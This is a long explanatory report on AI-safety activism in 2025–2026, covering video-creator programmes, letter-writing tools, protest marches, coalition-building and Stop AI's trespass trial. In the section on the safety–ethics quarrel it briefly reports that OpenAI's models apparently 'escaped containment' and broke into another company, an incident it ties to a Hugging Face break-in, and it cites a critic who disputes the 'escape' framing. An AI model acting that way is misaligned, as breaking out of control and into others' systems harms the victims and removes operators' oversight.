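PauseAI relies largely on worried people searching for something to do. Campaigners who make videos try to reach people who aren't searching, and some ask viewers to write to a politician.

### One video a day

In July 2026, nearly 60 video creators moved into Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where rationalists hold conferences. They came for Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long residency that MIRI helped fund. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, they lived there rent-free as long as they each posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day. Anyone who hadn't posted by 11:59 p.m. had to leave. The videos could be about anything, provided they weren't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". If nobody had dropped out, the group would have posted about 1,800 videos.

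The organisers included the blogger Aella, Ronny Fernandez of Lighthaven and a MIRI employee who goes by keltan. They hoped to find people who could explain AI risk more engagingly than researchers do, but they repeatedly told the creators that they didn't have to mention AI. They reasoned that someone who wins a loyal audience with jokes or fashion advice can later talk to that audience about AI, and that viewers will trust a familiar face more than a campaigner. The organisers also wanted to befriend people who might become famous, so that "if we ever need to call on them, then we can," as keltan said.

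Some of the residency's results fit the theory. Avalon Warren, who had over 1.3 million followers and mostly posted about hair, make-up and fashion, made a video about the break-in at Hugging Face. Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, got more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes for a TikTok that corrected false claims about how much water data centres use. The correction removes one reason to dislike the AI industry, which makes it an odd success for a programme about the dangers of AI. Most of the creators had no viral hit, and the most viewed video in the residency's feed was a joke about a friend who texts her ex-boyfriend.

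Keltan hoped the residency would produce more views per dollar than advertising. Abramovitch and Chen (2025) estimate in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that promoting a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents per 15-second view. At that price, the residency would have to produce about 33 million views per million dollars spent to match advertising, and the views on NessAiver's video alone would have cost about $180,000 to buy. When Transformer's article appeared, the organisers had not yet fully reviewed the results, but their website already had a button for applying to the next round.

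### Eight weeks in San Francisco

The Frame Fellowship chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco from January to March 2026 to make videos and other material about AI safety. Its advertisement, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and advice from established YouTubers such as Robert Miles.

One of its two founders reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026) that the creators produced over 260 pieces in eight weeks, with an estimated 7 million views. The average was about 27,000 views per piece, although one hit could account for most of the total. Some creators also used their audiences to organise protests or build tools for contacting politicians.

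The founder adds that 60% of the group, which must mean six or seven people, later received funding or contracts from organisations including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, BlueDot Impact and the Seismic Foundation. This shows that AI safety organisations wanted to hire them, but it provides little evidence of the creators' effect on viewers, because those organisations already agreed with the message.

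A second group of 14 began a ten-week programme on 7 September. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* describes a former CNBC correspondent, a journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN, and a film-maker with two awards from the Cannes advertising festival. Several were to spend the programme working with a particular organisation. One would make videos for the Center for AI Safety, and another would help MATS attract more applicants. Unlike Plz Don't Kill Us, which gave beginners a place to experiment, Frame was starting to supply campaign and research groups with professional communicators.

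### Sponsored videos and a documentary

AI safety groups have reached young, technically minded viewers through sponsored posts with Hank Green, a well-known maker of educational videos, according to the Italian site MeteoWeb's summary of an April 2026 Washington Post report. The summary doesn't include what the groups paid or how many people saw the posts.

The same summary describes an eight-week course that taught influencers who normally covered romance novels, climate change or gadgets to talk about AI catastrophe. The course was almost certainly Frame, although MeteoWeb places it in Berkeley. Transformer notes that the Post's article opened at Lighthaven, which may explain the confusion.

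Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in *The AI Doc*, a big-budget documentary. MeteoWeb reports that the film has had millions of views, but doesn't say whether these were full viewings or included trailers and clips. The figure is hard to compare with other view counts because a trailer presents much less of the argument than the full film.

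Cheaper films have also found an audience. Suzy Shepherd wrote and made *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama, for under $20,000. It had about 500,000 views by 2025, at a cost of no more than about 4 cents a view.

### From a video to a legislator's inbox

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, uses videos to get people to send letters to politicians. A creator explains the danger and asks viewers to follow a link to an online tool, where they can send their representatives a message that ControlAI has already written.

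Other groups have similar tools. Users of the Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* choose which offices to contact, enter their address so the software can find the right politicians, and tick the issues they care about. They then preview a draft, which they can edit before the Center sends it. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a guide for German voters, recommends ControlAI's tool to people with only three minutes to spare and suggests that others write their own questions.

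The best-documented example is a video that the YouTube channel Siliconversations released on 30 May 2025, called *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick was to email a representative with ControlAI's tool. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025) reports that the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views:

emails per view = 2,000 / 80,000 = 0.025, or 2.5%

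A much more elaborate animated film that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but produced far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video. Even if it had produced 2,000, the rate would have been only 0.14%. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, written by someone who also makes videos about AI, attributes the difference to how viewers were asked. Siliconversations spent the whole video urging people to write, while most videos about AI risk leave a link in the comments.

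The 2.5% figure is the ratio of emails to views, so the share of viewers who wrote was probably lower. ControlAI (2026) reports more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States between December 2024 and January 2026, or about five messages each. An American has two senators and one member of the House, so a single visit to the tool can easily generate three messages. If the Siliconversations viewers who wrote also sent five each, there were about 400 of them, or one for every 200 views.

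ControlAI also published 14 videos in that period with creators who had over 20 million subscribers combined. The 30,000 letter-writers equal 0.15% of that total. This is only a rough guide to the videos' effect, because many people subscribe to several channels, most don't see every video, and some letter-writers must have found the tool another way. A later page, *ControlAI's Work in the US*, puts the total at over 195,000 messages and invites readers to join a local chapter, so the letter can also be a first step towards volunteering.

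### What the letters achieved

Large numbers of messages don't necessarily persuade politicians. In March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill that could ban TikTok, the company sent its users a notification with a link for calling their representatives. Fortune (2024) reported hundreds or even thousands of calls, and suggested the campaign might do more harm than good. Congress passed the law the following month. Unlike ControlAI's supporters, TikTok was defending its own business, but a legislator's office may discount mass messages prompted by any organisation. The congressional staff who said an email could sway an undecided member were talking about personal emails.

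The most detailed assessment of ControlAI, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), is not independent. To their credit, lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They also say that they took their data on the campaign from ControlAI and let it comment on a draft.

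By 5 May 2026, 125 British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords. Alex Sobel MP, a supporter, had proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

Most of the signatures came from face-to-face lobbying. About three members of staff held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after one. Meanwhile, people on ControlAI's British mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author estimate won 5 to 10 signatures:

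emails per signature = 10,000 / 10 to 10,000 / 5 = 1,000 to 2,000

By comparison, staff needed about two meetings for each new supporter. The emails may have helped more than this comparison suggests, since an MP who has heard from constituents may be more willing to accept a meeting. They also take little staff time. But the British results don't support the idea that ControlAI's letters are what changed politicians' minds.

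Letters have had more influence in a larger campaign. Lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI's campaign with eight others, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. From 2005, the Big Ask persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change. Over 100 organisations helped, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But most people had already heard of climate change, while ControlAI often had to explain superintelligence from the beginning.

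Politicians who sign the statement also commit to less than ControlAI wants. The statement says that experts have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but doesn't mention a ban, so the 125 signatories don't necessarily all support one. Similarly, many Americans who want AI to slow down don't want it to stop.

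The great majority of the messages seem to have gone to the United States. ControlAI counts its meetings there with members of Congress and their staff but gives no similar estimate of how many people the letters persuaded. A neutral researcher could ask legislators' offices how many letters they received and whether the letters changed anyone's position.

### The price of two hours' attention

Abramovitch and Chen wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety projects by cost, as they can compare charities that prevent malaria. Their calculation for one hit video shows how this works. In 2025, 80,000 Hours released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* on its channel AI in Context. The video dramatises AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes humans. It cost about $126,000, of which $75,000 was staff time. By December it had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing,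 according to Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*. Combining the cost with the later audience figures gives:

cost per view = $126,000 / 8,900,000 = 1.4 cents

average viewing time = 1,400,000 × 60 / 8,900,000 = 9.4 minutes

minutes per dollar = 1,400,000 × 60 / 126,000 = 667

Paid promotion on YouTube buys about 8 minutes of viewing per dollar, so the video was roughly 80 times as efficient. But nobody knows in advance which video will be a hit. If 80,000 Hours had made nine equally expensive failures for each success, the average would fall to 67 minutes per dollar, still about eight times the figure for paid promotion. Any promotion spending not included in the $126,000 would lower the average further.

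A minute of one video may be worth more than a minute of another, so Abramovitch and Chen adjust for quality:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience, Qf is how well the video conveys its message, and Qm is how much the rater agrees with that message. An average member of the public has a Qa of 1, while the president of the United States might have a Qa of a billion. The standard for Qf is an average video by Robert Miles. When asked about AI safety YouTubers, everyone named him first. Good channels produce an estimated 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

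Such estimates depend heavily on the viewing data and on which costs are counted. Abramovitch and Chen gave one creator's TikTok clips a score of 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. In *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, the creator replied that they had undercounted his viewing time about tenfold and had counted $24,000 of work when he had done $8,000 worth under his grant. His numbers gave a score of 389. Abramovitch accepted that some of the data might be wrong but insisted on counting unpaid work, which he said brought the cost to $26,000. Combining the creator's viewing time with Abramovitch's cost gives 389 × 8 / 26, or about 120.

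Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the creator was defending his own work and Chen later co-founded the Frame Fellowship. Such figures also help to raise money. Mox, which proposed a three-month fellowship for 20 video creators, told potential supporters that a dollar bought about 120 minutes of attention and called this "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

### What viewers remember, believe and do

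Watching a video, believing its argument and acting on it are separate outcomes, and a video can achieve one without the others.

| Video or programme | Views | What else its makers or commentators counted |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context, first video | 8.9 million | 1.4 million hours watched |
| AI in Context, second video | 2.7 million | 419,000 hours watched |
| Frame Fellowship, first group | about 7 million | six or seven creators funded or hired |
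| NessAiver on water use | over 6 million | over 800,000 likes |
| Rational Animations with ControlAI | 1.4 million | far fewer than 2,000 emails |
| Siliconversations | 80,000 or fewer | over 2,000 emails |

The video with the smallest audience in the table produced the only large, documented response from viewers. Martin Percy, commenting on Abramovitch and Chen's work, pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether people understood a video, changed their beliefs or behaved differently. He thought "cost per view" would describe what they had measured more accurately. Another reader, Lucia, suggested tracing each step from money spent to a reduction in risk. An Animal Charity Evaluators staff member, commenting on the AI in Context retrospective, praised the videos but asked what result they were meant to achieve.

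Evidence of changed beliefs is harder to collect. AIGSI × AISGF, which advertises on Reddit, reports on its fundraising page that users placed themselves, on average, nearly halfway along a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The average leaves out everyone who ignored the advert or didn't answer, and people often misremember what they used to think. A project proposed on the funding site Manifund would test how well YouTube's engagement figures predict what viewers learn.

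ControlAI believes repetition is essential. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour expect the average person to need at least 7 to 10 views of each key message to remember it. They say $50 million a year would pay for about 2 billion advertising impressions, as well as lobbyists and other work. If an advertiser could show each person a message exactly ten times, 2 billion impressions would be enough to show one message to 200 million people, or three messages to about 67 million.

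The LessWrong post *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* estimated that this budget would give about a 10% chance of a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). A reader objected that a footnote described the estimate as coming "mostly" from "gut feeling", and the authors changed the title.

Michael Dickens doubts that repetition is worth so much, because he suspects the hundredth minute of viewing matters far less to a person than the first. Abramovitch disagrees. He thinks hardly anyone takes action after a clip of under a minute, while a long podcast or a book might lead to a change of career. If Dickens is right, a residency full of short videos makes sense, because campaigners should try to reach as many new people as possible. They should instead keep returning to people who have already shown some interest if Abramovitch and ControlAI are right.

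Campaigners can't fully control which of these they do, because recommendation systems choose most of the audience. TikTok and YouTube show a video to the people they predict will keep watching. For a video about superintelligence, many of those people will have watched others like it. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that fans of the subject tend to subscribe to all the channels, so adding up the channels' views greatly overstates how many people they reach. Some creators also pay to promote their videos. An unusually low number of likes can reveal this, according to the same source, which gives the example of a podcast with 20,000 views and only 50 likes.

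### Charges of alarmism and hidden sponsorship

MeteoWeb reports that critics accuse the video campaigns of excessive alarm and of distracting from bias and job losses. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that readers can worry about existential risk and these other problems at the same time. The charge of alarmism depends more on whether the warnings are true. Miotti and colleagues say they are telling people what leading AI scientists already believe, and that softer language has left politicians unaware of the danger. This is a fair defence of discussing extinction, but it is less convincing as a defence of a video title promising that a 17-second trick could stop AI from killing the viewer.

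Sponsorship raises a different problem, because viewers may judge a warning differently if they know who paid for it. The rules Transformer lists for Plz Don't Kill Us don't include telling viewers about MIRI's support. Guests get a month's free lodging and may post about anything, which is different from being paid for a particular message. When Transformer asked about the charge of astroturfing, most of the creators and organisers shrugged it off. Camden, a creator, agreed that the residency fitted "the technical definition". Wyn, another creator, said that artists have always needed resources and succeed because people connect with their work. This explains why someone might accept the support, but not why viewers shouldn't be told about it.

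The organisers' main answer is that they didn't tell anyone what to say. Fernandez said he would encourage creators to argue against taking existential risk seriously if they wanted to. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the residency's videos and saw none that made that argument. The organisers had picked the participants, and people who think the danger is nonsense were unlikely to apply to a programme called Plz Don't Kill Us. Fernandez also admitted that people have "some incentive to agree" with whoever runs a programme.

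Transformer's reporter thought the lack of a political argument was a bigger weakness than the funding. An attack on billionaires might appeal to left-wing viewers, and a defence of the family might appeal to conservatives, but the organisers avoided both. CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the creators, suspected that without a moral argument the programme could only reach people who already agreed with its founders. CJ also urged the organisers to give up control of the message, but wasn't convinced they were willing to "let go of being right".

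## The 2026 marches and the attempt to build a wider coalition

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group with quite different complaints about AI. Pull the Plug wants ordinary people to decide how companies and governments use the technology. Transformer called the march the biggest AI protest Britain had seen.

Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. Its main demand is for citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen residents hear evidence on a subject and recommend what to do. Climate campaigners have long made the same demand, with little success.

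### Who marched in London

The usual estimate is 300 marchers at the peak. Pull the Plug's total of 500 for the day included an indoor discussion afterwards. Real Media's sympathetic report, *Pull the Plug*, put the crowd at only a couple of hundred.

The marchers stopped outside the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. They officially called on Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to say publicly that they would support a global pause under a treaty. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said "I think so" when asked if he would.

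The speeches covered much more than a pause. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a court case against Apple, talked about corporate power. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, said that electricity requests for planned data centres exceeded Britain's peak demand in February. In the crowd, an illustrator carried a flag calling AI "the thief of everything", and a computing graduate feared extinction. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that week, but the people he asked hadn't followed it. This suggests the invitation had reached well beyond regular readers of AI news.

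Much of the recruiting took place online. People registered through Luma, an events website, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* advertised the march to climate protesters. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a LessWrong post by one of the marchers, guessed from the Luma sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. If so, PauseAI accounted for about 75 of the 300 marchers, half as many as its British director, Joseph Miller, believed.

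Other clues fit Miller's estimate better, though none of them is a proper count. According to the post, about half the placards carried PauseAI messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's, although the organisers had handed many of these out. At the discussion afterwards, three of the six people at the author's table were mainly worried about extinction.

### San Francisco and a conditional demand

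In March a group called Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported nearly 200 protesters, and Michaël Trazzi, an organiser, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put turnout at anywhere from a few dozen to a couple of hundred, and described the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white.

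One of the speakers writes in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that most of the marchers seemed to think AI was quite likely to kill everyone. Volunteers had handed out flyers and promoted the march, but almost everyone came because they knew someone who was going. The speaker compares this to a new band whose first audiences are friends and friends of friends. Few strangers seem to have come, which helps explain why the crowd was less varied than London's, where several organisations had invited their own supporters.

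Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if every other major company credibly does the same. A company that paused alone could lose customers and researchers to its rivals. The conditional promise carries much less of that risk, because the company would not have to pause until the others do.

The novelist Robin Sloan joined the group's second march, on 11 July, because he admired this demand. Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Transformer argues that such a hedged demand limits how many people the group can rally. Both may be right, since a precise condition could appeal to someone who has followed AI for ten years and mean little to someone who fears losing a job.

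| March in 2026 | Organisers | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | 200 (Real Media) to 300 at the peak (Transformer); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) |
| San Francisco, March | Stop the AI Race | a few dozen to 200 (Transformer); nearly 200 (Futurism) |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Stop the AI Race | "low hundreds" (Sloan) |
| London, 21 November | PauseAI UK | "hundreds" (A News) |

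Anthropic has come close to accepting the demand. Sloan quotes a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The Institute added that someone must first build systems to check that everyone has really stopped. Astral Codex Ten reported that in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to "pace the frontier", which is also weaker than a promise to pause. Nothing published shows that the marches influenced either statement.

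### The quarrel between safety and ethics campaigners

The London march brought together AI safety campaigners, whose main fear is extinction, and AI ethics campaigners. The two camps have distrusted each other since before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 the philosopher Émile Torres published an article about the "dangerous ideas" of existential risk and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later linked the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to eugenics. Safety campaigners worried that if they campaigned on present harms, legislators would deal with those and ignore the risk of extinction.

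Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna are among the best-known critics of AI safety. Nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) told anxious readers that talk of an AI apocalypse was ultimately "the narrative of Big Tech". In their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call the people who fear AI and the people who promote it "two sides of the same coin". They argue that both groups believe AI development is inevitable and will produce something autonomous and powerful, which will benefit humanity if people handle it well.

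Their case is strongest as an argument about responsibility. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Treating the machine as the source of danger also draws attention away from the people who run it. "Models Don't Go Rogue", an article by Eryk Salvaggio that Bender and colleagues recommend, disputes that OpenAI's models "escaped containment" in July. Describing the incident as an escape leads people to ask how to contain software better, rather than who should pay when a company runs software that breaks into another company.

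Artists lose income to systems trained on their work, and poorly paid workers prepare the training data, which is often traumatic. Gebru told Wired that the talk of doom is "meant to distract us" from harms like these. Bender and Hanna say the evidence for the extinction scenarios is thin or nonexistent.

Safety campaigners march to stop AI, which is a good answer to the charge that they think it is inevitable. The speaker in San Francisco attacked "the lie of AI inevitability", and a banner at the July march carried the same message. Bender and Hanna's description fits company executives much better than it fits PauseAI. As for the charge that campaigners distract from present harms, Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about catastrophe did not make readers less worried about those harms.

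Campaigners can also point out that the industry is funding opposition to them. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. However, a company could gain both from using fear to impress investors and from lobbying to prevent strict rules.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether AI could become capable enough to overpower humanity, and knowing who profits from the warning isn't enough to answer that question. If AI could become that capable, people need the warning even if it helps a company sell shares, but otherwise campaigns about extinction are wasted effort, whether or not they help the industry.

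### What each side gains and gives up

Lurken says campaigners don't have to choose between present harms and "less likely but very serious scenarios". Some measures would help with both. Slower development, for example, would give illustrators time to defend their copyright and researchers time to work on alignment.

Joining forces with other groups gives safety campaigners greater numbers and the help of people who know how to protest, but less control over the message. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* was written by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. The marcher disliked hearing complaints about monopolies and nuclear power, felt that the march had turned into a general left-wing protest against big technology companies, and would probably skip another one if PauseAI organised it with a group the marcher disliked. A chant telling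 "techbros" to get "back in the basement" caused particular offence and set off a long argument in PauseAI UK's own chat.

A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the alliance had increased turnout without diluting the message much, and argued that worry about ordinary people losing power to AI leads naturally to worry about extinction. Pull the Plug's later recruits give this some support, because the group began by demanding citizens' assemblies but came to attract people who feared a catastrophe. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined because of the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

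Pull the Plug was also using tactics that other AI campaigns had rejected. In October, Emma filmed two fellow members unfurling a banner and shouting at an industry dinner in a London hotel, where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. A month earlier, another member had climbed on a chair at an AI conference and made a speech. The video received 153,000 likes on Instagram, but Pull the Plug had about 300 members at the time, so even a very popular video may bring in few activists. An alliance with the group could win PauseAI some of that attention, but the public might also blame PauseAI for protests it didn't choose.

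PauseAI UK organised the November march in London on its own, and the three marchers Yeni Şafak quoted all talked about extinction or superintelligence. The march still drew hundreds of people. The summer's news had made AI a much bigger subject by then, so the turnout doesn't show that the alliance was unnecessary.

The Future of Life Institute has tried to build a larger alliance in the United States. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, including union officials, religious leaders, progressive organisers and supporters of Donald Trump. The attendees didn't know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises a report in The Verge. The institute had invited technology executives to its 2017 AI conference, but it excluded the industry from this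 meeting.

The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published on 4 March. It has 34 principles under five themes, such as keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists three of the declaration's demands: a ban on legal personhood for AI, compulsory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Ralph Nader, a left-wing former presidential candidate. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations, among them PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

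The coalition gives unions and child-safety groups a well-funded partner in the institute, which was spending $8 million in the same period on advertisements in five states under the slogan "Protect What's Human". Safety campaigners gain allies whom politicians already have to listen to, and who can speak to both conservative and progressive voters. That could make AI less likely to become a cause for only one party.

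The 34 principles are less precise than the 30-word statement the institute published in October 2025, which Bannon also signed. That statement demanded only a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Anyone who signs a list of 34 principles may care about only a few of them. If Congress offered labels and child protection but no limits on superintelligence, some members of the coalition could accept the deal and stop campaigning. None of the three measures Dawn lists would by itself stop a company from building superintelligence, although the threat of prison might make its executives more careful.

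Ethics campaigners are divided over such alliances, which some consider a mistake in any form. Bender and colleagues describe "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" as part of the problem because, they argue, these coalitions spread the idea of an AI apocalypse to politicians "who should know better". But Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of surveillance by technology companies, signed the declaration.

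### Quiet influence or public pressure

Safety campaigners also disagree about whether to involve the public. For most of the field's history, people in AI safety took jobs in AI companies, governments and research institutes, and tried to persuade colleagues in private. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game".

Supporters of working within governments and AI companies can point to more results than supporters of public campaigning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included transparency rules. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited experts from leading AI companies to test those companies' models, and other countries set up similar bodies. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had promoted. Within AI companies, researchers secured computing power for alignment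 work.

Several of these gains proved fragile. Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the European Union has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. A sympathetic official can lose an election, and a company can change its position when a competitor catches up. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says the climate movement learned decades ago not to trust industry, and complains that some people in AI safety still treat certain AI companies as "good guys". Researchers inside a company may also make it look responsible while it continues to build more powerful models.

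Quiet persuasion can backfire. Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* as a warning, but the book also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. When a researcher asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's biggest mistakes, their main complaints included "being too insular".

Advocates of public pressure have fewer results to cite so far. They mostly point to other movements, especially the climate movement, whose groups used tactics ranging from street protests to buying shares in energy companies. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says this variety worked because everyone shared the goal of limiting global warming. People who worry about AI have no shared goal. Hollywood writers, opponents of a local data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence could each get what they want while the others do not.

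Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that a mass movement would promote crude or unworkable proposals, and that the public would associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects safety campaigners to be outnumbered by passionate allies who misunderstand the problem. His example is water use by data centres, which many protesters consider a major harm and many AI researchers consider exaggerated. Rogers thinks such critics underestimate the public's ability to understand a complicated subject, but takes the danger of polarisation more seriously. De Simone agrees that polarisation is a danger, because climate change became a partisan issue in the United States as the movement grew.

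Public campaigning and policy work can help each other. An official who wants stricter rules has a better chance if ministers also hear from voters, and protesters need someone who can turn "slow down" into the text of a law. MIRI now does both, with one team that warns the public and another that helps policymakers work out a response (MIRI, 2025).

### A march that needs 100,000 people

A very small march can make a cause look weaker than it is. PauseAI supporters once planned a march in Washington, with a permit and speeches, from the Capitol to the State Department to demand an AI treaty. Seven people went, according to PauseAI DC's event page, *DC March for an AI Treaty*.

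MIRI has tried to avoid this by asking people to promise to march in Washington only if 100,000 people make the same promise. The march would call for an international treaty banning superintelligence. According to the sign-up page, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence*, MIRI will aim to give at least a month's notice if it reaches the target, and will put its effort into other strategies if it doesn't.

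This arrangement is called an assurance contract, and it solves a coordination problem. Many people might join a huge march but not a tiny one, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. If they all expect a tiny march, they all stay at home, which keeps the march tiny.

Suppose that a trip to Washington would cost someone $500 in money and effort. Taking part in a march of 100,000 would be worth $2,000 to her, and a tiny march would be worth nothing. If p is the chance that the march is huge, her expected gain is:

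without a pledge = p × $2,000 − $500

with a conditional pledge = p × ($2,000 − $500)

Without a pledge, the trip is worth making only if she thinks p is above 25%. At 1%, she would expect to lose $480. With the pledge, she travels only if the march is going to be huge, so at 1% she still expects to gain $15. Signing makes sense however pessimistic she is, and each signature makes the march more likely.

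The pledge can't be enforced, and one LessWrong user pointed out that even with 30 days' notice, they would be free on fewer than half of all days. If half of those who signed came, the march would have 50,000 people. Someone might also stay home because one person makes little difference to a crowd of 100,000, so the calculation works only for people who want to be there.

Raymond Arnold, who designed the page, argued in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* (2026) that a crowd of 100,000 would show politicians that fear of extinction isn't a fringe concern. Some readers wanted to start with 10,000 people in San Francisco, where many supporters already live. One cited Moscow in 2011, where a rally against election fraud drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and the next drew twice as many. Arnold replied that the Moscow protests were very large from the start. He also thought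 a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, because either would require recruiting far beyond AI safety circles and asking famous people for favours.

Arnold worried that a long series of protests would turn into general hostility to technology, which the LessWrong author complained of in London two weeks later. But Arnold also guessed that a march of 100,000 would need a "bigger tent" than the page offers. The page states the belief that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Several readers wanted to stop superintelligence but weren't that certain, and one who signed anyway thought the wording would put others off.

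MIRI had 711 pledges in mid-February 2026 and 1,056 by 31 May, about 1% of its target of 100,000. Another 1,896 people had asked for updates without promising to march. Pledges grew by about 100 a month over that period, and at that rate MIRI would need more than 80 years to reach its target. If pledges instead kept doubling every six months, as they were on course to do that spring, it would reach the target in the second half of 2029.

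The pledge was still open in August, when MIRI listed it among the things supporters could do. The May count came before the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, and before Astral Codex Ten urged its readers to sign in September, so the total has probably grown faster since. It would still have to grow almost a hundredfold from the May figure before signers were committed to travelling to Washington.

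## Stop AI, the attack on Sam Altman's home and the dispute over violence

Some campaigners think lawful marches will not stop AI companies in time. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and agreed that the cause needed peaceful civil disobedience. PauseAI doesn't allow this, so in 2024 they helped found Stop AI, according to Morgan (2026). PauseAI would let development resume once people could make it safe, but Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

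Reichstadter had used such tactics for other causes. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

### A chained door and a week in jail

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reports that police told them they could keep protesting on a public pavement a few feet away. They refused to move, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

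One of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. By June 2026 a jury had convicted her of trespassing, unlawful assembly, refusing to disperse and interfering with a business. The judge dismissed the business charge on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Custody credits halved the term, which she began on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* repeats a claim that hers was the first jail sentence linked to an anti-AI protest.

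Stop AI had hoped that a court would consider the danger of AI itself. In November 2025 an investigator walked on stage during a public talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and handed him a subpoena to appear in court. The group announced that "a jury of normal people" would consider the threat of extinction for the first time in history. Kaufmyn used a necessity defence, arguing that she had broken the law to prevent a greater harm, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her.

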